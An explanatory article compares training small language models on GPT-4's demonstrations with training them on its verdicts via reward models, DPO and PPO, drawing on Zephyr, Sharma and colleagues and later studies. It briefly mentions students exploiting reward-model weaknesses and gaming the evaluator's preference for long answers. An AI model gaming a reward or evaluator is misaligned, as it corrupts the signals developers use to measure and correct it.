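# GPT-4 as judge and reward signal: when AI feedback teaches a model more than demonstrations do

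## How does a model learn from GPT-4's answers, and how from its verdicts?

Large language models are trained in two phases. During pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over a vast body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any passage but is a poor assistant. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and a remark about the calendar. The second phase, post-training, trains the model to answer the question and stop.

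Post-training needs examples of good answers or judgements about answers, and at first people supplied both. During 2023, many developers of small open models began getting them from a stronger model instead, usually GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. GPT-4 could write answers for the smaller model to imitate, or it could compare answers from other models, and the developers could then train the smaller model towards the answers GPT-4 rated higher. Both methods transfer some of GPT-4's ability to the smaller model, but they work quite differently. Much of the early evidence for the second method came from recipes that didn't separate the effect of the method from the quality of the model giving the judgements.

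The student is the model being trained (papers on reinforcement learning call it the "policy"). The teacher is a model that writes answers for the student to imitate, and a demonstration is a prompt together with such an answer. The judge, or critic, is a model whose verdicts become the training signal. The evaluator is the model or person that grades the student after training. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) also distinguish teacher, critic and evaluator in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, a study from Stanford University and the Toyota Research Institute. The distinction matters because GPT-4 can fill all three roles in one experiment. When the judge and evaluator are the same model, a high grade shows that the student has learned that model's preferences, but not whether people share them.

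### Imitating answers

Learning from demonstrations goes by the name of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Take the prompt "Why do leaves turn yellow in autumn?" and a teacher's answer, which explains that the green pigment breaks down and uncovers yellow pigments that were there all along. The student already assigns some tiny probability to that exact string of words. SFT adjusts the student's parameters to raise it, by minimising

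L(SFT) = −E[ log p(y | x) ],

where x is the prompt, y the demonstrated answer, and E an average over all the demonstrations. Because the student produces text one token at a time, log p(y | x) is a sum with one term per token, each term being the log-probability of that token given the prompt and the part of the answer before it. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the sum comes to −42 for the leaf answer. The loss on this example is then 42. A few training steps might bring the sum up to −40 and the loss down to 40.

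In SFT, every token of the demonstration counts as correct, including those that carry only the teacher's habits. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) at Hugging Face fine-tuned a student on UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million dialogues generated by GPT-3.5, GPT-4's weaker predecessor. The student capitalised words incorrectly and tended to preface replies with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. The team corrected the capitalisation in the data, filtered out the unwanted replies and kept about 200,000 dialogues. SFT itself could not mark such phrases as bad, because it only raises the probability of what is in the data.

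### Learning from verdicts

The feedback route is based on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but a language model replaces the human annotators. Anthropic introduced this version, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in 2022 as part of its Constitutional AI method. It normally starts from a student model that has already had some supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

The developers sample two answers to the same prompt from the student. For the leaf question, suppose answer A gives the pigment explanation and answer B claims the cold dries the leaves out. The developers ask the judge which is better, and it picks A. The prompt, the winner and the loser form a preference pair. The developers repeat this over many thousands of prompts to build a dataset of pairs.

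A pile of verdicts cannot by itself score an answer that the judge has never seen, so the next step is to fit a reward model, a model that gives any answer a numerical score r. Developers often build one from a pretrained language model by replacing its output layer with a layer that returns a single number. To connect scores with verdicts they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

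P(A beats B) = σ( r(A) − r(B) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training minimises −log σ(r(A) − r(B)), averaged over the pairs, which pushes the winner's score above the loser's. If the fitted model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.5, the gap is 0.7 and the predicted chance that the judge prefers A is about 67%. Adding ten to both scores would not change that prediction. A score of 1.2 means nothing on its own, because comparisons can identify only differences in reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

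Now the student can train against the reward model. The objective is to maximise

E[ r(y) ] − β · KL(π, π₀),

where π is the student as it changes, π₀ is the frozen copy from the end of SFT, and the average runs over answers that the student itself produces. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's distribution of answers has moved from its starting point, and β sets the price of moving. Liu and colleagues give the reason for the penalty: the reward model is imperfect, and a student free to drift can exploit its weaknesses without getting any better.

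This objective has an exact solution. The best student gives each answer the probability

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. In other words, start from the old probabilities and multiply each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Suppose that after SFT the student's log-probability is −42 for answer A and −38 for answer B, so that it is about 55 times likelier to write the wrong explanation. With β = 0.1, the reward gap of 0.7 multiplies the odds in favour of A by e⁷, roughly 1,100, and the best student is about 20 times likelier to write A than B. With β = 1 the factor would be only 2, and B would remain the favourite by about 27 to 1. A good deal hangs on β.

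Z is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute the solution directly for a real language model, and developers approximate it by trial and error. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm of the early systems, the student writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the update raises the probability of answers that scored higher than expected. A separate value function estimates the expected reward, and a clipping rule keeps each update small. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a later variant that needs less compute, drops the value function and compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. Both algorithms are on-policy, meaning they learn from answers sampled from the current student or a very recent version of it.

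### Doing without the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford published in 2023, reaches the same objective by reading the exact solution backwards. If the best student follows from the reward, then the reward also follows from the best student:

r(y) = β · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) + β · log Z.

The awkward constant Z depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for A and B, and it cancels as soon as one subtracts one reward from the other. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference. Putting the expression into that formula gives a loss in which no reward model appears:

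L(DPO) = −E[ log σ( β · log( π(A) / π₀(A) ) − β · log( π(B) / π₀(B) ) ) ].

At the first step the student is identical to its frozen copy. Both ratios are one, both logarithms zero, σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss on the leaf pair is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose that some training later the log-probabilities look like this, with β again at 0.1:

| | Answer A (preferred) | Answer B (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
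| Log-probability after SFT | −42 | −38 |
| Log-probability now | −40 | −43 |
| Change | +2 | −5 |
| Change times β | +0.2 | −0.5 |

In the last row, the difference is 0.7, σ(0.7) is 0.67, and the loss has fallen to 0.40. The student is now about 20 times more likely to write A than B. Training against a reward model with a gap of 0.7 would have produced the same ratio, which is what it means for the two methods to share an objective. The pair's pull on the student has also weakened, because it is proportional to the probability that the formula gives to the wrong verdict, which has fallen from 0.5 to 0.33.

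Only the difference between the columns enters the loss. If A had fallen to −45 and B to −48, the changes would be −3 and −10, the gap would still be 7, and the loss would still be 0.40, even though the student had become less likely to give the good answer. With SFT on answer A, the loss would rise whenever that answer became less likely. And with one verdict per pair, a wider gap always lowers the loss, so nothing in the loss stops the student at 0.7.

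DPO and PPO can produce different results even though they share an objective. The derivation of DPO assumes that the Bradley-Terry formula describes the judge correctly and that the student is flexible enough to represent the best solution. DPO also usually trains on a fixed set of answer pairs, while PPO keeps collecting new answers. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports an advantage for PPO of up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general domains, so the choice of method has a modest effect.

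A third arrangement keeps the reinforcement learning and drops the reward model. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024) describes the usual form of RLAIF, which trains a reward model on the preferences of an off-the-shelf language model, and reports results comparable with those from human feedback in summarisation and dialogue. In the direct form, the judge scores the student's answers during training, and its score replaces r in the objective, so no preference pairs or fitted approximation are needed. This requires a call to the judge for every answer that the student samples. With DPO or a reward model, the judging is finished before the main training begins. The advantage of the direct form is that the judge's feedback is always based on the student's current answers, whereas a reward model reflects only the kind of answer it was fitted on.

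Usage varies, even within one study, on whether DPO on a judge's verdicts counts as reinforcement learning. The February 2024 preprint by Sharma and colleagues uses the term RLAIF throughout, although its experiments use DPO. In the NeurIPS version later that year, they write "learning from AI feedback" (LAIF) and define it as SFT followed by either reinforcement learning or DPO. They keep RLAIF for an appendix where they train with PPO, and describe that setting as using an online reinforcement-learning algorithm, in contrast to an offline equivalent such as DPO. They don't explain the new name, but the contrast suggests they chose it because the student in DPO does not learn from answers that it samples during training. For comparing verdicts with demonstrations, the broad sense of RLAIF, which includes DPO, is more useful because the information comes from the same source with either method.

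### How the judge delivers a verdict

Judging can be pairwise or pointwise. A pairwise judge reads two answers and names the better one. Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4 a simple pairwise prompt from AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chat models. The prompt contains one worked example, in which a serious description of an ophthalmologist's job beats a joking one, followed by the instruction and the two candidate answers to it. The judge must name the winner without explaining. A pointwise judge grades each answer separately, and developers who need pairs create them by comparing grades.

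*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known pointwise dataset of 2023. It contains 63,967 prompts, each answered by four models drawn at random from a pool of 17 that ranged from small open models to GPT-4 itself. GPT-4 then graded every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using a written description of each grade, and had to give a rationale. It saw all four answers to a prompt at once, so although each answer received its own grades, GPT-4 assigned them in comparison with the other three.

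Cui and colleagues also had GPT-4 give each answer an overall grade without seeing the other answers. A reward model trained with these overall grades predicted human choices in OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons 62.0% of the time, against 65.2% for one trained with the four separate grades. On three other sets of human preferences, the two models' accuracy differed by no more than about a percentage point. The experiment changed both how fine the criteria were and whether GPT-4 saw the answers side by side, so either change may explain the difference on WebGPT.

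A judge that grades answer A above answer B often doesn't choose A when asked to pick between them. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) collected both ratings and rankings for the same pairs of answers and found that they disagreed in 60% of comparisons, for human and AI annotators alike. Better judges than those of 2023 may well be more consistent, but a set of pairs made from grades need not match the set that the same judge would have produced by choosing. The order and length of the answers can also sway a judge, whether it is grading or choosing.

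### The open recipe of 2023

Zephyr, which Tunstall and colleagues released in October 2023, combined these parts. The team started with the base model Mistral 7B and ran SFT for one epoch (a single pass through the data) on the cleaned UltraChat dialogues, so the teacher at this stage was GPT-3.5. They then ran DPO on UltraFeedback, with β at 0.1 and GPT-4 as the judge. For each prompt, they took the answer with the highest average grade as the winner and picked one of the other three at random as the loser. They chose a random loser rather than the worst answer because this made the pairs more varied and the task harder.

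In the textbook procedure, the student writes the answers in the pairs, but Zephyr's all came from UltraFeedback's pool of models. That made the recipe inexpensive, since the verdicts already existed and a training run took two to four hours on 16 graphics processors. Zephyr beat Llama 2 Chat 70B on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades replies in two-turn conversations from 1 to 10. Llama 2 Chat 70B is ten times Zephyr's size, and Meta had trained it with a large amount of human feedback.

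Tunstall and colleagues trained several versions of the student to find out how much of this came from the verdicts. The table adds the final model to their comparison. The AlpacaEval column gives a win rate, the share of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 picks the student's answer over one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only, no SFT | 4.76 | 30.8% |
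| SFT on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| The same, then SFT on UltraFeedback's top-graded answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then one epoch of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then three epochs of DPO (final Zephyr) | 7.34 | 90.6% |

The final model scored 0.70 points higher on MT-Bench than SFT alone, and about five percentage points higher on AlpacaEval. After one epoch of DPO, the AlpacaEval score had moved by less than half a point, well within the margin of error of about 1.2 points on each figure. By then the student was also starting to overfit badly, to the point of ranking the training pairs perfectly, but two more epochs still improved its scores. The version without SFT never properly learned the format of a conversation.

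In the middle row, another epoch of SFT on the answers GPT-4 had graded highest made the student worse, while DPO on the same dataset made it better. This comparison gives little evidence about imitating GPT-4, because each SFT answer was the best of four from a mixed pool of models. If the draw was even, GPT-4 was among the four for only 4 prompts in 17, and for the rest the top-graded answer came from a weaker model.

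GPT-4 was also the evaluator on both benchmarks. Tunstall and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work, since GPT-4 is known to favour models distilled from it and long answers that may be wrong. Their comparison has a deeper problem that a neutral evaluator would not remove. Between the SFT and DPO stages, the student switched from imitating answers to learning from comparisons, and the model supervising it also changed, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Except in the minority of pairs that contained GPT-4's own text, the student learned from GPT-4 only through its verdicts. The improvement might show that verdicts teach something demonstrations do not, but it might equally show that GPT-4 is a better source of supervision than GPT-3.5, whatever form the supervision takes.

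Sharma and colleagues observe that the popular demonstration sets of the time, including Alpaca, UltraChat and ShareGPT, consisted largely of GPT-3.5's answers, while the newer preference data used GPT-4's labels. Any recipe that drew on both, as Zephyr did, had a judge stronger than its teacher. Telling the two explanations apart requires a student trained to imitate GPT-4's own answers to the same prompts, and none of Zephyr's versions was trained that way.

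## Do GPT-4's verdicts add anything that GPT-4's own answers do not?

Sharma and colleagues trained students to imitate GPT-4's own answers, a comparison missing from Zephyr. These students did as well as, or better than, students that imitated GPT-3.5 and then learned from GPT-4's verdicts. Much of the improvement in the 2023 recipes therefore probably came from using a better model, whose answers could have taught the students as much as its verdicts did. It is harder to say whether verdicts add anything beyond that, because several experiments that used one strong model as both teacher and judge did find gains from its verdicts.

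### One set of prompts, two ways to use GPT-4

The prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. Sharma's team kept only the single-turn conversations, which left about 46,000 prompts, each with its original GPT-3.5 answer. They then collected answers to the same prompts from GPT-4 and the first version of Anthropic's Claude, which gave them three sets of demonstrations that differed only in the teacher. The students were open models that had only been pre-trained, including Llama 7B, Mistral 7B, the larger Mixtral 8x7B and models from the Yi and DeepSeek families.

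The demonstration route trained a student with SFT on the answers to all the prompts. The feedback route used only 10% of those answers, roughly 4,600, for SFT. For each of the remaining 41,000 or so prompts, the team paired an answer from the teacher with one sampled from the student, asked the judge which was better, and trained the student on the verdicts with DPO. They kept the SFT share small because they mainly wanted to test feedback. A student needs some SFT before feedback can help it, but Llama 7B improved quickly over the first tenth of the demonstrations and barely at all over the rest.

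With GPT-3.5 as the teacher and GPT-4 as the judge, the feedback route has the same mismatch between teacher and judge as Zephyr. GPT-4 contributed only about 41,000 choices between two answers. When GPT-4 was the teacher on the demonstration route, the student was trained on a full GPT-4 answer to every prompt.

The team used AlpacaEval to compare responses with those of text-davinci-003, as in Zephyr's tests. In each case, the same model served as judge and evaluator, with the same prompt template for both roles. The results with GPT-4 in both roles were as follows.

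| Teacher | SFT on all prompts | SFT on 10%, then DPO on GPT-4's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Baseline | Gains that can exceed 10 points, but much smaller for Llama 7B |
| GPT-4 | Equal to or better than GPT-3.5 demonstrations plus GPT-4 verdicts, for every student | Little or no better than SFT on all of GPT-4's answers |

The gain in the top row, which made AI feedback popular, is real, but SFT on GPT-4's answers produces at least as large a gain with a simpler procedure. Sharma and colleagues reasonably did not think this result was obvious in advance. AI feedback trains the student on the same preferences that AlpacaEval measures, whereas SFT trains it on GPT-4's text, which GPT-4 may not rank highest.

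The bottom right cell is the closest test of whether GPT-4's verdicts add anything beyond what its own answers do. In it, GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations for the 10%, supplied one answer in each pair and then judged the pairs. After its short SFT stage, the student was already much better than it had been with GPT-3.5 as teacher, and the feedback that followed barely improved it further.

This cell is a flawed test of GPT-4's verdicts, though, because the outcome is rarely in doubt when GPT-4 compares its own answer with a 7B student's. In *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024), GPT-4-Turbo judged five answers from a student based on Mistral 7B against one of its own. At the start of training, an average of 0.49 of the five won, or about one in ten. If the odds were similar for Sharma's students, about nine in ten verdicts would have favored GPT-4's answer, which the team could have assumed without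 asking. DPO on such pairs teaches the student to write more like GPT-4 and less like itself. This added little to imitating GPT-4, but the result doesn't show what GPT-4 could have taught by judging more evenly matched answers.

The pattern was the same when Claude replaced GPT-4 as judge and evaluator. Students trained on GPT-3.5's answers gained over 10 points from Claude's verdicts, and SFT on Claude's answers matched or beat that result. The team also tested Claude as both teacher and judge, and saw no improvement from the feedback. However, they ran this version on Llama 7B, the student that had improved least with GPT-4's feedback, so it was an easy test of their thesis.

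### The mismatch hypothesis

Sharma and colleagues conclude from these results that feedback beats SFT by a significant margin only if the base model is strong enough and the judge is more capable than the teacher. If the teacher is as capable as the judge, SFT on the teacher's answers is enough.

The hypothesis also suggests why feedback from people works so well. Reinforcement learning from human feedback has a long record of improving on SFT, and the team warn against reading their result as a challenge to that record. People who have to write thousands of answers may lack the time or knowledge to write detailed ones, yet may still prefer a detailed answer when they see it. In that case, they are better at judging answers than at writing them. GPT-4, by contrast, writes a long, careful answer as readily as a short one. Judging may even take more work than answering, since the judge must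 read the prompt and two answers before choosing.

Cost was a serious obstacle to collecting GPT-4's verdicts in 2023. *Automatic Pair Construction for Contrastive Post-training* (Xu, Rosset et al., 2023) estimated that having GPT-4 label preferences for the five million examples behind Microsoft's Orca model would cost $150,000 in API fees alone.

### Swapping the pairs

The condition about the base model rests largely on results from Llama 7B. That model responded poorly to feedback, perhaps because its answers were too weak for the judge's comparisons to teach it much, or because it couldn't make use of the comparisons. To separate these explanations, Sharma and colleagues trained Llama 7B on preference pairs containing Mistral 7B's answers, and Mistral 7B on pairs containing Llama 7B's. The table gives the win rates.

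| Student | Pairs with Llama 7B's answers | Pairs with Mistral 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Each figure has a standard error of 1.6 to 1.8 points. Both students did 2.6 points better with Mistral's answers, which is about one standard error of the difference between two figures. Changing the student moved the win rate by 23.5 points. The team conclude that the result of feedback may depend more on the base model than on which answers the judge compared. They speculate that DPO can only work with the internal representations the model learned in pre-training.

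The table is weak evidence that a student gains nothing from verdicts on its own answers. The figures are final win rates, so they include any lead Mistral 7B had before feedback. The swap also changed only one answer in each pair, since the other was GPT-3.5's in both datasets. A student that learned mainly from GPT-3.5's answers would score about the same either way.

### The attempt with PPO

DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, so a reinforcement-learning algorithm might have done better. In an appendix, Sharma and colleagues repeated the AI-feedback training with PPO on Mistral 7B, starting from SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts. They fitted a reward model to the pairs used for DPO, and it matched GPT-4's choice in 84% of 512 held-out comparisons.

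PPO improved the AlpacaEval win rate by at most 3.36 points, DPO on the same verdicts by 14.43, and SFT on GPT-4's answers by about 20. Taken at face value, these results extend the main finding to online reinforcement learning.

It is safer to treat the PPO result as a failed run. PPO and DPO have the same objective and here used the same verdicts, and a well-tuned PPO run can slightly outperform DPO. The 11-point shortfall therefore suggests a problem with the training procedure, and the team suspect their limited computing resources. To save memory, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. They report five combinations of learning rate and KL coefficient, with changes from −0.9 to +3.36. The best used the highest learning rate, so an even higher one might have done better.

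Xu and colleagues got an even worse result with the same approach. They trained reward models on pairs that had worked well with DPO, then ran PPO with a standard open-source library and tried three KL coefficients. The resulting student won 0.0% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval. We can't learn much about GPT-4's verdicts from either result.

### Which way the design leans

The case for demonstrations is stronger because some choices in the main experiment favored feedback. The evaluator applied the same preferences that the student had trained on, through the same prompt template. Each pair also included an answer from the teacher, whereas the standard procedure samples both answers from the student. Sharma and colleagues tried both and found that including the teacher's answers produced better students, so they kept them to show feedback at its best. A student on the feedback route trained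 on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts and GPT-4's verdicts on most of them, yet it did no better than a student that trained only on GPT-4's answers.

Other choices put feedback at a disadvantage. For SFT, the team tried three learning rates, trained for up to nine epochs and kept the best checkpoint. For DPO, they trained for three epochs, with one learning rate and one value of β (0.05) for every model. They also did not try DPO after SFT on all of GPT-4's answers, which is how a developer would normally combine the two.

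The pairs also put feedback at a disadvantage. The team built them once, before DPO began, and in the main experiment the judge never compared two of the student's own answers. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, says that training on fixed pairs often works by reweighting behaviour the model could already produce, and may not correct mistakes that arise only when the model continues from its own text. The teacher's answers made the pairs more useful in a single round of DPO, but the student got no verdicts on the answers it was writing by the end.

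The length limit might have lowered scores for both imitation and preference training. The team cut prompts to 256 tokens, and cut answers so that prompt and answer together fitted into 512, which is something like 2,000 characters of English. Students imitating GPT-4 must have lost the ends of its longer answers. Preference training commonly makes students write longer answers, which GPT-4 tends to reward as an evaluator, and the limit restricted this effect.

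The whole comparison also depends on AlpacaEval, where a high score can be misleading. *RLHF roundup 2024*, from Interconnects, a newsletter on language-model training, describes PPO-trained models that scored highly on a length-corrected version of AlpacaEval and were still "extremely yappy and a little unhinged". Students on either route could exploit this weakness, so it does not clearly favor either one. With 805 prompts and standard errors of about 1.7 points, the test could also easily miss a real improvement of two or three points, so finding "little or no" gain from GPT-4's verdicts does not rule out a small one.

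Sharma and colleagues write in their abstract that the improvements from the feedback step are "virtually entirely due to" the use of a teacher weaker than the judge. Later in the paper, they make what they call a "limited claim", that replacing people with an AI in the human feedback framework might give suboptimal results, both in performance and in value for money. They add that AI feedback may still be a promising and scalable method if the pairs include good enough answers and the judge labels them well. The experiments support this limited claim. The abstract's claim holds for the students, prompts and pairs they used, but it needs support from other set-ups before anyone applies it to AI feedback in general.

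### Results that point the other way

An early disagreement came from an experiment with no judge. Xu and colleagues collected answers to the Alpaca dataset's 52,000 instructions from OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the older InstructGPT. They paired the answers and assumed that the stronger model's answer was better. This assumption is usually right, since GPT-4 beats InstructGPT in 95.3% of AlpacaEval comparisons.

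The researchers gave Llama 7B one epoch of SFT on GPT-3.5's answers and three more on GPT-4's, after which, they report, further SFT no longer helped. One epoch of DPO on pairs of GPT-4 and InstructGPT answers then raised the model's AlpacaEval win rate from 62.1% to 66.5% against a Llama 7B trained for one epoch on GPT-4's answers. On a second set of 218 prompts, also graded by GPT-4, the win rate rose from 48.1% to 62.5%. The researchers note that GPT-4 may slightly favour models trained to imitate it, in which case these figures would understate the gains.

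The preferred answers in the DPO stage were the same GPT-4 answers the student had already trained on three times. DPO added an InstructGPT answer beside each one. So a contrast with worse answers can teach something after imitation has levelled off. Sharma's experiment did not test for this, because it stopped SFT after a tenth of the prompts and then switched to pairs. But GPT-4 gave no verdicts on the InstructGPT pairs, so the result can't be credited to its judgement.

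*Direct Nash Optimization* makes it possible to separate the effect of the contrast from that of the verdicts. The student was Orca-2.5, a version of Mistral 7B after one epoch of SFT, and GPT-4-Turbo was both teacher and judge. The researchers split the UltraFeedback prompts into three parts and trained the student in three rounds. In each round, the latest version of the student wrote five new answers per prompt, and GPT-4-Turbo scored these and its own answer on a six-point scale. The researchers then used a DPO-style loss to train the student on pairs of answers whose scores clearly differed.

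They also trained the same student in several simpler ways. The win rates here come from AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares the student's answers with GPT-4-Turbo's, so they are much lower than win rates against text-davinci-003. The length-controlled column corrects for the evaluator's bias toward long answers.

| Further training of Orca-2.5 | Win rate | Length-controlled | MT-Bench | Average length (characters) |
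|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 10.8% | 6.88 | 1,174 |
| SFT on GPT-4-Turbo's answers | 8.0% | 11.6% | 6.92 | 1,420 |
| Two more epochs of SFT on the original data | 8.2% | 15.9% | 7.13 | 1,058 |
| DPO on UltraFeedback's fixed pairs | 18.2% | 19.5% | 7.38 | 1,884 |
| Three rounds, GPT-4-Turbo's answer always wins, no judge | 16.1% | 16.2% | 7.55 | 1,922 |
| Three rounds, only pairs where the judge prefers GPT-4-Turbo's answer | 19.2% | 21.6% | 7.46 | 1,795 |
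| Three rounds, the student's answers can win | 25.0% | 22.6% | 7.48 | 2,228 |

The paper compares the second row with the rows for preference training. Imitating GPT-4-Turbo added one point to the win rate, while learning from its verdicts added 18. This seems to contradict Sharma's result directly, since the teacher and the judge were the same model.

Much of the gap disappears after correcting for answer length and comparing against a stronger SFT baseline. The student that learned from verdicts wrote answers almost twice as long as before, and correcting for length shrinks its gain from 18 points to about 12. SFT on GPT-4-Turbo's answers also understates what SFT can do, since two more epochs on the student's original training data reached 15.9% after the length correction. The version with no judge, where GPT-4-Turbo's answer always counted as the winner, reached only 16.2%.

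Adding the judge raised the length-controlled figure to 21.6% when the judge only discarded pairs that GPT-4-Turbo's answer had not clearly won, and to 22.6% when the student's answers could win too. The verdicts themselves seem to account for five or six points, which is better evidence for their value than the headline comparison. MT-Bench doesn't confirm this gain, since the version with no judge scored highest of these versions, but MT-Bench has only 80 questions. The student's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 63.5% to 54.2% over the three rounds.

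The rounds may also explain why Sharma and colleagues found so little. At the start, the student hardly ever beat GPT-4-Turbo, so always preferring GPT-4-Turbo's answer would have been right most of the time. By the last round, an average of 1.9 of the student's five answers beat GPT-4-Turbo's, and in 64% of the new training pairs the student's answer had won. Without a judge, training would have pushed the student away from many of those answers. GPT-4's verdicts become useful once the student is close enough to GPT-4 for the result to be uncertain. Sharma's students had only one round of pairs, all collected while they were still far behind.

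### When the student has already had good training

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares SFT and AI feedback without using GPT-4 in training. It uses Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, to train the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For SFT, the large model wrote answers to prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For feedback, the small model wrote two answers to each prompt, the large model scored them, and DPO trained the small model on the 40% of pairs with the widest score gaps. Because the small model wrote both answers, the feedback training included no demonstrations from the large model.

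The researchers had the judge score answers in three ways: a single score from 0 to 100, four grades in the style of UltraFeedback, or a score on each item of a checklist. The 72B model had written a checklist of yes-or-no requirements for each prompt beforehand, and short programs checked the items that code can verify, such as whether a text contains a given word. In the table, IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench measure how well a model follows detailed instructions, and Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval compare its general answers with another model's.

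| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval (length-controlled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 78.1 | 82.6 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| SFT on the 72B model's answers | 66.9 | 73.5 | 81.4 | 32.6 | 33.3 |
| DPO, single score | 73.0 | 76.1 | 81.5 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| DPO, four grades | 71.5 | 80.0 | 80.8 | 52.8 | 38.7 |
| DPO, checklist | 77.3 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

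Imitating the 72B model's answers (SFT) made the student worse on all five measures, including a drop of nearly 19 points on Arena-Hard. Training on single-score verdicts from the same model harmed the student less but didn't improve it. Only the checklists raised all five scores. Because the teacher and judge were the same model, the mismatch hypothesis predicts that feedback should do little better than SFT, but it did much better. Whether feedback improved on the original student, though, depended on what the researchers asked the judge.

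SFT damaged the student even though the teacher was ten times its size. The most likely reason is that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been through its maker's post-training, and imitating answers to a different set of prompts undid some of it. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports a starker case, in which the answers came from models smaller than the student. It paired answers from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with answers from a 1.7-billion-parameter one and treated the larger model's as preferred. Two 8-billion-parameter students got worse when they imitated the preferred answers and better when they learned from the same pairs by preference tuning. SFT pulled the students towards a model weaker than they were, which preference tuning avoided by using the pairs only to indicate which direction was an improvement.

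SFT and DPO are more evenly matched when the student has had no post-training. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* reports that SFT on WildChat raised the share of FollowBench tasks on which the base version of Qwen2.5-7B met every constraint from 38.8% to 55.8%, while DPO with checklists raised it to only 51.7%. On IFEval, DPO with checklists scored about three points higher than SFT on average. On Arena-Hard, SFT cut the base model's score from 19.6 to 8.8, while DPO left it almost unchanged. Sharma and colleagues started all their students from base models, which have the most to learn from good demonstrations.

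## How much can a verdict teach, compared with a demonstration?

A demonstration carries hundreds of times more information than a verdict. This may partly explain why students fresh from pre-training learned a lot from GPT-4's answers but little more from its verdicts. But much of the information in a demonstration is useless to the student, so the amount of information alone is a poor guide to how much the student learns. A more serious limit on feedback is that a judge can only choose among sampled answers, and a weak student rarely samples a good one.

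### Counting bits

Information theory measures a message by the uncertainty it removes. If a judge's choice between two answers is as unpredictable as a coin toss, learning the choice removes one bit, and no choice between two options can remove more on average. If one side wins with probability p, the average is

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p),

which comes to 0.47 bits when p is 0.9. GPT-4's verdicts between its own answers and a 7B student's were probably about that lopsided. At that rate, the 41,000 or so verdicts that Sharma and colleagues collected would hold about 19,000 bits between them, or 2.4 kilobytes.

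A demonstration holds −log₂ p(y | x) bits for a student that gives it probability p(y | x). The leaf answer from the first section, with a natural log-probability of −42, holds 61 bits. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* compares GPT-4's estimated size with its estimated training data and gets about 3 bits of model capacity per token. If a demonstration also carries 3 bits per token, a 200-token answer holds about 600 bits. This assumption is rough, and a pre-trained student may well predict ordinary prose better than this rate implies. Even at half a bit per token, the answer would hold a hundred times as much information as the most informative verdict.

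Grades carry more information than choices between answers. GPT-4 gave each answer in UltraFeedback four grades on a five-point scale, which carry at most 4 · log₂ 5, or 9.3 bits, per answer. Zephyr's developers then reduced the grades for four answers to one winner and one loser, which discarded most of this information. GPT-4's written rationales contained far more, but DPO does not use them.

The same count applies to reinforcement learning with a single reward per answer. In an experiment from Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, a model attempted about 10,000 mathematics problems 32 times each and received a reward for each correct answer. At one bit per attempt, the run supplied at most 320,000 bits. The lab found that even the smallest version of LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, did as well as training the full model. That version still had 3 million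 trainable weights, far more than it needed to store 320,000 bits.

### Why bits are not usefulness

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) starts from the puzzle of why reinforcement learning works when rewards carry so little information. Part of the explanation is that most of the bits in a demonstration concern things that don't matter. Some of the 61 bits in the leaf answer specify that green pigment breaks down, while others specify that the answer opens with "In autumn" rather than "Leaves". The SFT loss counts both kinds of bits equally.

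*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) explains this in terms of signal and noise. When a model samples k answers to a prompt and each gets a right-or-wrong reward, the rewards provide at most k bits of useful information. But features of an answer that affect the reward vary with it, while the influence of irrelevant features cancels out over many samples. A student learning from rewards might therefore need to store much less than one learning from demonstrations.

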